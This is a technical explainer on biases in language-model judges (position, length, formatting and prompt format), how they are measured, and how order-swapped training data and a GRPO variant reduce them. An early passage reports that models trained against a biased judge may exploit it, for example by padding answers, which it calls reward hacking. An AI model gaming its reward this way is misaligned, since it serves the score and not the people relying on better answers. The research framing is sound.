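# Training Language Model Judges on Swapped, Reference-Dropped and Perturbed Examples

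## What a generative judge does, and how its biases are measured

A generative judge is a large language model that reads a question and one or more answers, then writes a verdict on the answers, often with reasons. Developers use such judges to compare chatbots and to produce scores for training other models. A judge may favour an answer for its place in the prompt, its length or its layout, and a judge trained on one kind of prompt is less accurate on another. Some remedies change the judge's training examples. Researchers swap the two answers and flip the label, mix examples with and without a reference answer, or add answers that look good but are wrong. Whether a remedy works depends partly on how bias is measured, because the common measures count quite different things.

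### From prompt to verdict

Most judging is pairwise, meaning that the model sees one question and two answers and picks the better answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical prompt. It starts with an instruction, followed by the user's question and the two answers, labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The instruction lists what to weigh (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail), calls for a short comparison, and fixes the form of the verdict as A, B, or C for a tie, which lets a program extract the letter from the text.

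A judge can also grade a single answer from 1 to 10, and it can use a reference answer as a standard of comparison. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, OpenAI's GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had written beforehand. In *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023), the judge writes a score for each answer, and the higher score decides the verdict. The judge gives its reasons last or not at all.

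Older automatic metrics compare an answer's wording with that of a reference, which works badly for open questions. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the question is how many albums a band with two would have had after making two more. The answer "4" scores zero on word overlap with the reference sentence, while an incomplete sentence containing only the band's name and a verb scores 0.30. Human readers would not make that mistake, but they are slow and expensive; Zheng and colleagues paid theirs $20 for 20 questions. The smallest JudgeLM model judges 5,000 pairs of answers in three minutes on eight graphics processors when it gives no reasons. Prompted GPT-4 also agreed fairly well with people. Excluding ties, it matched human experts on 85% of votes about first-turn answers, while the experts matched one another on 81%.

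Judges also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, which trains a model toward the answers that score well. If the judge favors long answers, the model can raise its reward by padding. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, warn that models trained this way may learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of improving their answers, a failure called reward hacking. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is most pronounced when two answers are close in quality. This makes it a particular worry here, because two answers sampled from the same model will often be close.

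A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that relies on instructions alone, without being trained to judge, so the way to change its behaviour is to change the prompt. A fine-tuned judge has been trained further on examples of judgments. Each example pairs a filled-in prompt with the desired verdict, and training adjusts the model's weights to bring its output close to that verdict. If the better answer comes first in most of the examples, training will reinforce picking the first answer.

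Zheng and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B, a small open chat model, as a judge with prompting alone and after training. With prompting alone, it gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 11% to 16% of pairs, depending on the prompt, and between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs did not follow the required format. After training on 20,000 votes by human users, it gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs. The trained version made no format errors because they had turned it into a classifier that can only output one of three labels, so it no longer writes its verdict as text.

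### Four biases

Position bias is a preference for the answer in a certain place in the prompt, regardless of its content. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two answers about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 rated whichever answer came first as more detailed and picked it as the winner.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with a question about decimals. One answer is "0.9 > 0.11". The other introduces a detailed examination of the decimal values but concludes that 0.11 is greater. A judge with length bias picks this longer, incorrect answer.

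Formatting bias, which Zhou and colleagues call "beauty bias", is a preference for attractive layout, such as headings and bold text. In the same example, the wrong answer now has a bold heading, "Analysis Summary", and the false inequality is also in bold.

Prompt-format bias is the loss of accuracy when a judge trained with reference answers has to work without them, or the reverse. For example, a judge trained only on prompts without a reference gives worse verdicts when a prompt includes one, even though it has more information. Zhu and colleagues found this in their own models and named it "format bias". It arises from a mismatch between the prompts used in training and the prompt used later, so it is a fault of fine-tuned judges. Formatting bias, despite the similar name, is caused by how an answer looks, and any judge can have it.

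### The MT-Bench tests of 2023

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing and maths. To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues wanted pairs of answers of similar quality, so they had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice. They then showed every pair to three prompted judges in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
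|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The remaining outputs had format errors. The prompt included an instruction to avoid position bias. When Zheng and colleagues removed both that instruction and the request for an explanation, GPT-4's figure fell from 65.0% to 62.5%, a difference of two questions out of 80. GPT-3.5's fell further, from 46.2% to 38.8%. Part of Claude-v1's bias was toward the assistant's label rather than the answer's position. When the assistants had other names, it favoured the first answer in only 11.2% of pairs and the second in 28.7%.

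These pairs were chosen to be hard, and verdicts changed less often on easier ones. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model, 98.8% of its verdicts stayed the same after the swap. Consistency also varied by subject. GPT-4 kept its verdict on 86% of pairs in maths and in coding, but on 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities.

The length-bias test used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the rephrased items were placed in front of the original ones, so a list of five became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version for 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it for 2 (8.7%). The sample is small, but the design is clean because the padded answers are longer without saying anything more.

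Later judges are less prone to some of these biases. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 prompted judges released up to March 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off or limited in the models that had it. On MT-Bench, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Position bias varied far more. Among the 17 judges whose verdicts were compared across answer orders, the share of MT-Bench verdicts that changed with the order ranged from 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.9% for the small Qwen 3 8B.

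Norman and colleagues used a single pairwise prompt and caution against generalising, so their results don't establish that length bias is gone. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of news articles, and the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs. The figure fell to 57% when they held all summaries to a tenth of the article's length. Some of the longer summaries' original wins may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more.

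Once length was controlled, order became the main source of bias. When Zarei and colleagues allowed no ties, between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped when the order was swapped, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom could shift their preference from the first summary to the second. The early pattern of favouring the first answer does not hold for all judges. In the summary comparisons of *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders once.

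Measured position bias depends on the test set as well as the judge, so a single figure for GPT-4o-mini would mean very little. In runs by Norman and colleagues, swapping the answers changed 12.7% of the model's verdicts on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench, a set of pairs labelled for objective correctness. On long written answers, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that the same model chose the answer in the same position in both orders on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset.

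### Judging twice

Zheng and colleagues proposed a simple remedy that leaves the judge as it is. Run it twice, with the answers exchanged the second time, and declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times. If the verdicts conflict, call it a tie. (They also mention placing answers at random, which balances out over many comparisons but does nothing for any single pair.)

The rule stops position alone from deciding a winner, but it requires running every comparison twice and produces many ties. A comparison with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick between two anonymous chatbots, shows these ties. Zheng and colleagues compared three judges with about 3,060 human votes each, first counting conflicting verdicts as ties and then dropping every vote where either the judge or the human had a tie.

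| Judge | Agreement with people, ties included | Agreement, ties dropped | Votes left after dropping ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 1,475 |

With ties dropped, the judges look nearly equal. They differ in the last column, which shows that Claude-v1 produced a usable comparison on fewer than half of the votes. Some of the lost votes are ties that the human voters chose, but those are much the same for all three judges.

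A tie made this way is also ambiguous, since the judge may have found the answers equal or may have strongly preferred whichever came first. Zhu and colleagues call the procedure a compromise that doubles the time without making the judge more reliable. Ties are also a problem when the verdicts are used as a reward, because they leave no preferred answer to train on.

### Agreement and the measures of order

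Agreement is the share of verdicts that match a label, which may come from people or from a stronger model:

agreement = matching verdicts / all verdicts

Two judges who guess at random agree half the time when there are two possible verdicts and a third of the time when there are three. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of that drop, since the chance level of one third that they cite would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, which the agreement figure excludes. Either way, an agreement figure means little unless the reader knows how ties were handled.

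The measures of order bias all start by having the judge compare N pairs of answers in both orders. The verdict stays the same on C pairs, shifts toward whichever answer comes first on F pairs, and shifts toward whichever comes second on S pairs. Zhu and colleagues count partial shifts too, so a pair belongs to F if an answer wins when it comes first but only ties when it comes second. R is the number of pairs on which the judge picks the right answer in both orders.

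Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. It picks the same answer both times on 79 pairs, whichever answer comes first on 15, and whichever comes second on 6. These are rounded figures for one of the small JudgeLM models. Suppose also that the judge is right on 70 of the 79 consistent pairs.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | C / N | 79% |
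| Bias toward the first answer | F / N | 15% |
| Bias toward the second answer | S / N | 6% |
| Delta bias | difference between F and S, without its sign, / N | 9 points |
| Consistent accuracy | R / N | 70% |

Under the rule of judging twice, this judge would need 200 runs to deliver 79 winners and 21 ties.

Delta bias measures the net lean, so it can be small when large biases toward the first and second answers cancel. If 10 pairs in the example went to the first answer and 10 to the second, delta bias would be zero, yet 20 verdicts in 100 would still depend on the order. A judge that chose at random would also have a delta bias near zero, with a consistency of about 50%. On maths questions without a reference, the largest JudgeLM model had a bias of 7.76% toward the first answer and 8.16% toward the second. Its delta bias was therefore only 0.40 points, although 16% of its verdicts changed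 with the order. Similarly, in tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini was among the five least biased of 21 judges on a net measure, yet 13.7% of its verdicts flipped. Some of those flips may have little to do with position, because GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the less repeatable judges when it was given the same prompt again.

Repeatability is separate from consistency. A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable but has a consistency of zero. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time it saw the same prompt, with a reliability of 0.992, yet it had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges.

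A consistent judge can still be wrong. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, trained a judge to disregard the order of the answers and tested it on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench. It picked the same answer in both orders on 81.14% of the pairs, but the right answer in both orders on only 56.86%, so it picked the wrong answer both times on about 24%, or 85 pairs. Zheng and colleagues had earlier found that adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% but barely changed its agreement with people.

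Consistent accuracy guards against both problems, and it is strict: a judge that guesses at random in each order scores 25%. Ordinary accuracy is more lenient because it gives half credit for inconsistent verdicts. If ties are not allowed, a judge that picks the same position in both orders is right in exactly one of them, so its average accuracy over both orders is the consistent accuracy plus half of the inconsistent share. This gives 70 + 10.5, or 80.5%, in the worked example and about 66% for the judge of Xu and colleagues.

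### Bias sensitivity rate

The order measures cannot detect length or formatting bias. A judge that always picks the longer answer has a consistency of 100% and a delta bias of zero, because swapping the answers does not change which one is longer. Detecting such a bias requires altering the answers themselves and checking whether the verdict changes.

Zhou and colleagues do this in their benchmark JudgeBiasBench. They start with a pair whose better answer is known, add a misleading feature, typically to the worse answer, and compare the verdicts before and after. The bias sensitivity rate, or BSR, is

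BSR = pairs right before and wrong after / pairs right before

The count includes only pairs that the judge got right before the change. If its verdict was already wrong, a wrong verdict afterward is poor evidence that the added feature caused the error.

The BSR calculation excludes pairs that the judge got wrong at the start, so a weak judge's BSR is computed on a smaller and probably easier set of pairs. It also ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right, and there can be many of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 3,777 of the 4,504 original pairs. After the pairs were changed, 384 of those verdicts became wrong, which gives a BSR of 10.2%, but 291 other verdicts went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about two points. GPT-3.5's changes were much more one-sided, with 1,087 verdicts turning wrong and 118 turning right. A BSR is good evidence of bias when most of the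 changed verdicts go from right to wrong, but when the two directions are nearly balanced, part of the rate may be ordinary instability.

The position test in JudgeBiasBench can also miss a bias toward the second answer, because it always starts with the better answer first and then moves it to second. If a judge favors the first answer, some of its correct verdicts become wrong after the swap, which raises its BSR. But a judge that favors the second answer, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on summaries, is more likely to pick the better answer after the swap, so its BSR can be close to zero.

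## Swapping the order of answers in supervised fine-tuning

Order-swap augmentation tries to reduce the judge's bias toward answers in a particular position, whereas judging twice only exposes verdicts that depend on the order. Developers take a training example, exchange the two answers, change the verdict to match, and train on the result. The better answer then comes first about as often as second, so position no longer helps to predict the verdict.

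### Turning one example round

Zhu and colleagues print an example from JudgeLM's training data, with two answers to a request for an acronym from the letters ABCDEF. GPT-4, the teacher model whose verdicts JudgeLM is trained to reproduce, scored both answers and then gave its reasons in about a hundred words.

| Part of the example | As GPT-4 judged it | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | FIDE | A Better Comprehension of Digital Education Fund |
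| Answer 2 | A Better Comprehension of Digital Education Fund | FIDE |
| Scores, in order | 2, 10 | 10, 2 |
| Resulting verdict | Answer 2 wins | Answer 1 wins |
| Name that goes with the score of 2 in the reasons | Assistant 1 | Assistant 2 |

Each answer keeps its score, and a tie would stay a tie. Only the places and the names change.

The reasons are awkward to swap because they refer to the answers by name throughout. A program has to change every "Assistant 1" to "Assistant 2" and the reverse at the same time, since making one replacement after the other would leave all the names the same. A search for the two names also misses phrases such as "the first response".

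The printed example contains an error of this kind. One "Assistant 1" in the swapped reasons was not changed, so Assistant 1 is criticized for using only the letters in FIDE but receives a 10 a few sentences later.

A judge that Zhu and colleagues trained with swaps made a similar error when comparing two answers to a request to categorise four flowers. One answer gave each flower a type, such as shrub or annual, and the other just repeated the list. A judge trained without swaps gave 8 to whichever answer came first and 6 to the other, and its reasons praised the bare list when that came first. After training with swaps, the judge gave the categorisation 8 and the bare list 2 in both orders. But in one order, its reasons called the better answer "Assistant 1" in one sentence and "Assistant 2" in the next. Faulty swaps in the training data contain the same error, but a single example can't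 show that they caused it. The error didn't affect the scores here because JudgeLM writes them before its reasons. In a judge that reasons first, a wrong name could affect the scores.

### Swapping, doubling and balancing

JudgeLM swaps the order of answers within existing examples rather than adding swapped copies, so the number of examples and the training compute stay the same. The training command that Zhu and colleagues publish with their code sets the swap ratio to 0.5, which gives each example a 50% chance of being swapped.

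Other developers train on both orders. In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained Auto-J, a judge with 13 billion parameters, on 3,436 pairwise examples with GPT-4 verdicts. They added a copy of every pair with the answers swapped, and exchanged "Response 1" and "Response 2" in the written judgment to match. This doubled the pairwise data, so they also duplicated their 960 single-answer grading examples to keep the two tasks in proportion. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) also swapped all their pairwise data.

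Keeping both the original and swapped copies of every example puts the better answer first in exactly half of them, which random swapping does only approximately. With 3,500 examples the difference hardly matters overall, since random swapping will usually put the better answer first in 48% to 52% of them. But if only 50 of those examples concern tax law, the share among them could easily range from 36% to 64%.

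Balancing the labels alone does much less than swapping the answers. Suppose the first answer wins on 80 of 100 coding questions and 20 of 100 writing questions. Each position wins 100 times, so the labels are balanced, but a judge can still learn to pick the first answer for code and the second for writing. Swapping removes the pattern within each subject. Balanced totals can also hide a teacher's bias. If the teacher picks the first answer on most close pairs, adding easy pairs in which the second answer wins can balance the labels, but the bias on close pairs will remain in the data.

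Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, instead filtered their data by comparing GPT-3.5's verdicts in the two orders and removing every pair on which they conflicted, which left 300,000 examples. This removes the labels that most obviously came from position, but it requires a second teacher verdict for each pair. It probably also removes many of the close pairs, where position bias is strongest, so the judge is trained on few of them. Wang and colleagues still ran the finished judge in both orders and counted conflicts as ties. Li and colleagues also filtered their data, discarding GPT-4 verdicts that disagreed with existing human labels.

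On JudgeLM's validation questions without reference answers, Zhu and colleagues measured a consistency of 74.78% for PandaLM-7B and 84.34% for Auto-J. On three other benchmarks, Park and colleagues found averages of 67.3% and 80.5%, respectively. The gap is weak evidence about the effect of swapping, because Auto-J is also nearly twice as large as PandaLM-7B, starts from a newer model and learned from a stronger teacher. But even after training on both orders, Auto-J still sometimes changed its verdict when the answers were swapped.

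### Why swapping should work

Fine-tuning minimises log loss, which penalises the judge by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Leave ties aside, and suppose the first answer wins in a share t of the examples with a given kind of prompt. If the judge predicts that the first answer wins with probability p, its average loss is

loss = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

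This is lowest when p = t, so a judge does best on its training data by reproducing the frequencies in it, including those that come from the teacher's position bias.

Suppose the teacher compares answers A and B, and prefers A with probability u when A comes first and v when A comes second. For an unbiased teacher, u = v. Without swaps, an ideal student learns to predict u when A comes first and v when A comes second, so it copies the teacher's bias exactly. Randomising the order before the teacher judges doesn't prevent this, because the student still sees each label with the order in which the teacher judged the answers.

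Swapping after the teacher has judged breaks that link. Assume that the teacher was equally likely to see either order. A training prompt with A first then has two equally likely origins. Either the teacher saw A first and no swap took place, or the teacher saw A second and the swap moved it to the front. Across both origins, A wins with probability

(u + v) / 2

A prompt with A second has the same two possible teacher judgments behind it, again in equal shares, so A wins with the same probability. The ideal predictions are now mirror images:

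P(first wins, given A then B) = P(second wins, given B then A)

Suppose the two answers are equally good and the teacher picks whichever comes first 80% of the time, so u = 0.8 and v = 0.2. Without swaps, the ideal student also gives the first answer a probability of 80%, whereas with swaps it gives each answer 50%.

If the teacher always saw A first, the student's predictions in the two orders would still mirror each other, but they could be wrong in the same way. The student would give A 80% in both orders, which is consistent but incorrect. In a real dataset, each pair usually appears once, with one teacher verdict, so something like this happens on every pair where position decided the verdict. The averaging happens across many similar pairs. Some answers are labeled winners because of their position, but after swapping, those answers are equally likely to appear in either position. The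 teacher's position bias therefore becomes label noise, which makes learning slower and less accurate but doesn't push the student toward either position.

Swapping the answers cancels only biases that depend on their order. A teacher's preference for long answers, for example, remains after the swap. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) study this wider problem in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, where a judge trained on a teacher's verdicts also learns the teacher's preferences.

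### Why some bias remains

The derivation describes the best possible predictor for the training data, and fine-tuning doesn't reach it. Training starts from a model that may already favor the answer in one position. The network's design doesn't force it to treat the two positions alike, so it has to learn this from examples. With JudgeLM's listed settings (batches of 128 examples and three passes through the data), 3,500 examples give only about 80 weight updates, compared with more than 2,300 for 100,000 examples. Also, most of the text the model learns to predict isn't the verdict. In the acronym example, the verdict is two numbers, followed by a hundred words of reasons.

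Prompts unlike the training data are another problem, because the loss doesn't constrain the judge on them. Two judges could fit the training examples equally well and respond differently to order on new prompts. Zhu and colleagues partly showed this by testing the 33B JudgeLM after training with swaps. When the prompt included an ordinary reference answer, consistency was 92.37%, with a bias of 3.62% toward the first answer and 4.01% toward the second. When they placed the reference inside a 400-word paragraph, consistency fell to 89.00% and the bias toward the second answer doubled to 8.02%, while the bias toward the first fell slightly.

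Task difficulty also affects consistency. Xu and colleagues found that judges become less consistent as tasks get harder and are very inconsistent on reasoning tasks. The swap-trained 33B JudgeLM fits this pattern. Without references, its consistency was 92.36% on writing questions and 84.08% on maths.

A judge that gives each answer the same probability of winning in both orders can still give conflicting verdicts if it samples them from those probabilities. For example, if answer A has a 60% chance of winning in both orders, two independent runs will pick the same answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Always choosing the more likely verdict prevents this for a judge that writes a single letter.

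It may not solve it for a judge that writes two scores in turn, as JudgeLM does. Imagine that the judge considers three outcomes possible:

| Score for A | Score for B | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 40% |
| 7 | 8 | 30% |
| 6 | 8 | 30% |

The order of the answers can change the winner even when the probabilities stay the same. If A comes first, the judge gives A its most likely score, 8, and then gives B a 7, so A wins. If B comes first, the judge gives B its most likely score, 8, which has a probability of 60%, and A can then get only a 7 or a 6, so B wins.

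### What swapping did for JudgeLM

Zhu and colleagues collected 105,000 questions from four public datasets and had 11 open models answer them. They added the reference answers to the pool, drew pairs at random, and had GPT-4 score each pair and explain the scores. This cost about $4,000. They set aside 5,000 examples for validation, checking GPT-4's verdicts on these by hand, and used the other 100,000 to fine-tune Vicuna models of 7B, 13B and 33B parameters. Without this fine-tuning, Vicuna-13B could not produce a pair of scores for 77% of the validation questions.

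To isolate the effect of swapping, they trained the 7B model on 3,500 examples with and without it. The table shows the results of this test alongside those for more data, larger models, and a version that writes its reasons before its scores. All figures are percentages, except delta bias, which is in percentage points. None of the prompts includes a reference answer.

| Model and training | Examples | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency | Bias toward first | Bias toward second | Delta bias |
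|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain | 3,500 | 75.87 | 73.45 | 19.83 | 6.72 | 13.11 |
| 7B, with swaps | 3,500 | 76.51 | 78.89 | 15.34 | 5.77 | 9.57 |
| 7B, reasons first | 3,500 | 75.54 | 74.39 | 15.05 | 10.56 | 4.50 |
| 7B, plain | 10,000 | 78.89 | 78.25 | 17.30 | 4.45 | 12.85 |
| 7B, plain | 100,000 | 83.71 | 82.62 | 12.31 | 5.07 | 7.24 |
| 13B, plain | 3,500 | 80.61 | 78.91 | 14.68 | 6.41 | 8.27 |
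| 13B, plain | 100,000 | 85.87 | 83.01 | 11.53 | 5.46 | 6.07 |
| 33B, plain | 3,500 | 85.38 | 85.16 | 9.34 | 5.50 | 3.84 |
| 33B, plain | 100,000 | 90.06 | 87.93 | 6.85 | 5.22 | 1.63 |

Swapping raised consistency by 5.44 points, or about 270 of the 5,000 validation pairs. This removed a fifth of the order-dependent verdicts, but those that remained still favoured the first answer by more than two to one. Agreement rose by 0.64 points, or about 32 pairs, which is too small a gain to conclude much from without repeat runs. Zhu and colleagues also ran the comparison on LLaMA-7B, the older model from which Vicuna-7B derives. Consistency rose from 69.59% to 73.50% and agreement from 71.30% to 72.41%, so the gain in consistency doesn't depend on one starting model.

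The bias toward the first answer probably didn't come from the teacher. On the same validation set, GPT-4 slightly favoured the second answer (8.10% bias, against 6.10% toward the first), while the plain 7B student favoured the first by almost three to one. The student may have inherited this bias from Vicuna, or better answers may have happened to come first more often in the 3,500 examples. Swapping should help in either case, but turning the teacher's bias into noise can't have been the main benefit here.

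Swapping improved consistency about as much as using nearly three times the data or a model nearly twice the size. It cost much less than either, because a swapped example needs no new verdict from GPT-4. But more data and a larger model also made the judge more accurate, raising agreement by 3 and almost 5 points respectively. Model size had the largest effect on consistency. The 33B model trained on 3,500 examples was more consistent than the 7B and 13B models trained on 100,000.

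Delta bias can mislead, as the reasons-first test shows. Having the judge write its reasons before its scores cut delta bias by two thirds, far more than swapping did, but raised consistency by less than a point. The bias toward the first answer fell by 4.78 points and the bias toward the second rose by 3.84, so the judge's verdicts changed with the order of the answers about as often as before, but the changes were split more evenly between the two directions. Zhu and colleagues concluded that writing the reasons first somewhat reduces position bias. They still kept the scores first, because users can then skip the reasons and save time.

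### The same comparison at 100,000 examples

Zhu and colleagues don't report a test of swapping alone on the full dataset. They do report results for plain models trained on 100,000 examples and for finished models trained on the same number with all their methods. The prompts in these tests also contain no reference answer.

| Model | Agreement, plain | Agreement, all methods | Consistency, plain | Consistency, all methods |
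|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 83.71% | 81.11% | 82.62% | 83.57% |
| 13B | 85.87% | 84.33% | 83.01% | 85.01% |
| 33B | 90.06% | 89.03% | 87.93% | 91.36% |

The figures come from two tables but are largely comparable. Both tables report agreement with GPT-4 on the 5,000 validation questions, and the numbers are the same in the first version by Zhu and colleagues and in the later conference version. The plain 7B result for 3,500 examples also equals the baseline of the swap test, which suggests that the evaluation procedure was the same throughout.

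However, the finished models' training differed in more than swapping, because they were also trained to judge with reference answers. With the published settings, about half of their training prompts would have contained a reference, so they would have trained on roughly half as many prompts of the kind used in this comparison. That is a plausible reason for the lower agreement at every size, since swapping alone had slightly raised agreement in the small test.

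Swapping alone raised the 7B model's consistency by more than five points with 3,500 examples, but all the methods together raised it by less than one point with 100,000. This is roughly what one would expect if a larger dataset already teaches the model most of what swapping can. That explanation doesn't fit the 33B model, whose order-dependent verdicts fell by more than a quarter, from 12.07% to 8.64%, even though it started out the most consistent. Its delta bias rose from 1.63 to 2.46 points because the bias toward the second answer fell further than the bias toward the first.

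### A different result in OffsetBias

Park and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on a much larger set of about 268,000 human preference examples, plus 8,504 pairs in which the worse answer looks appealing but contains serious errors. They then repeated the training without swapped copies. They tested both judges on three benchmarks, showing them each pair in both orders. LLMBar tests whether a judge prefers the answer that follows the instruction, HHH Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench provides human and GPT-4 preferences.

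| Benchmark | Pairs | Consistency, with swaps | Consistency, without | Accuracy, with swaps | Accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 91.9% | 88.5% | 81.4% | 76.4% |
| HHH Alignment | 221 | 90.0% | 93.2% | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| MT-Bench | 2,354 | 88.4% | 88.3% | 80.5% | 78.7% |

Swapping raised consistency on LLMBar, lowered it on HHH Alignment and made no difference on MT-Bench. Both changes are small, about 14 pairs on LLMBar and 7 on HHH Alignment. Park and colleagues conclude that swapping doesn't significantly improve consistency but raises accuracy on all three benchmarks. The gain on HHH Alignment is one judgment out of 442, so the evidence for better accuracy comes almost entirely from the other two.

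The results differ slightly for consistent accuracy, which *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses to evaluate trained judges. Park and colleagues don't report it, but it follows from their figures for accuracy and consistency. Swapping raised consistent accuracy from about 71% to 77% on LLMBar and from 73% to 75% on MT-Bench, but lowered it from 85% to 84% on HHH Alignment, a difference of three pairs.

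JudgeLM showed almost the reverse pattern, with a clear gain in consistency and hardly any in agreement. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues trained their judge on over a quarter of a million examples, so it could have learned to disregard order fairly well without swaps, especially if the original order was already close to random. Its accuracy gain with swaps may simply reflect longer training, because adding a swapped copy of every pair doubles the number of training steps unless the developer shortens the schedule. JudgeLM's in-place swaps add no steps.

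Agreement and consistency can also diverge in experiments that don't test swapping. *VERA* (2026) describes a further-training method for adapting judges that improved agreement with human labels on Auto-J's test set, but average consistency was 4.56% and 3.15% lower than the strongest baseline's in two comparisons.

In Park and colleagues' experiments, the content of the training pairs affected consistency more than swapping did. When they left out the examples with deliberately erroneous answers but kept the swaps, consistency on MT-Bench fell from 88.4% to 80.7%. Leaving out the swaps had lowered it by 0.1 percentage points. A judge that can identify the better answer is less likely to choose by position.

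## Rewarding the same verdict in both orders

Supervised swapping trains a judge on both orders but treats a pair and its swapped copy as unrelated examples, so the training loss never compares the judge's verdicts in the two orders. Reinforcement learning allows that comparison because the judge writes its own verdicts during training and a program can score the verdicts from both orders together.

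### Learning from a checkable verdict

Reinforcement learning needs no written judgments for the judge to copy. The developer supplies only pairs with a known winner, such as two solutions to a maths problem of which one is wrong. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The judge reads a prompt and writes a group of judgments, sampling at random so that they differ.
2. A program extracts the verdict from each judgment and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known winner and 0 if it doesn't.
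3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group.
4. An update makes the better-than-average judgments more likely and the others less likely.

A common method for the last two steps is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives each judgment an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 12 of 16 judgments are right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right judgment has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. If only 4 were right, each of those would get +1.73. The rarer outcome therefore gets the larger advantage in absolute value. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the judge, and penalises it for drifting far from a reference model.

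Every word in a judgment gets the same advantage, so the developer doesn't have to write example reasons. But a correct verdict then gets full credit however the judge reached it. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer gets full credit whenever the better answer comes first.

### When swapped copies teach nothing

The simplest way to use swapping here is to duplicate every pair, as with Auto-J. GRPO then samples a separate group for each copy. Suppose a judge always answers "A", meaning the first answer, and writes 16 judgments in each order:

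| Place of the better answer | Reward for each of the 16 judgments | Advantage within this order | Advantage over both orders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Within each order all the rewards are equal, so every judgment's reward equals the average. (The formula would divide zero by zero, but training software adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so the result is zero.) The judge therefore learns nothing, even though it failed on every prompt in one order.

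A less extreme judge can have the same problem. If a judge answers "A" 97% of the time regardless of content, all 16 judgments will match in about 61% of groups. Separate copies help when a group contains exceptions. If 2 of the 16 judgments pick "B" when "B" is right, each gets an advantage of +2.65. So this kind of training can correct a moderate bias, but the prompts with the strongest bias provide the least information.

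### Linking the two orders

Xu and colleagues trained their judge, J4R, with a method that fills this gap. They call it Equivalent Initial State GRPO, or EIS-GRPO, because two prompts that differ only in the order of the answers are equivalent starting points for the same decision. The judge writes 32 judgments for each pair, 16 in each order, and each judgment's advantage is the sum of two terms:

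advantage = (reward − mean over both orders) / standard deviation over both orders + (reward − mean within this order) / standard deviation within this order

For the judge that always answers "A", the second term is zero. The first term has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the +1 and −1 in the table. The update makes "A" more likely when the better answer comes first and less likely when it comes second. Since the same weights produce both verdicts, the two effects on the judge's overall tendency to answer "A" should largely cancel, and the remaining effect should be to make the verdict depend on what the answers contain.

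Each update also has to use the answer order the judge saw. Swapping the answers changes the correct letter, so if "B" is correct for the swapped prompt, rewarding it as a reply to the original prompt would teach the wrong verdict.

The joint term could in principle do the work alone. Xu and colleagues explain why they keep the within-order term with an example in which the judge does well in one order and badly in the other:

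| Order | Reward | Judgments | Joint term | Within-order term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.5 | 12 | +1.044 | +0.577 | +1.621 |
| Easier | 1.0 | 4 | +0.285 | −1.732 | −1.447 |
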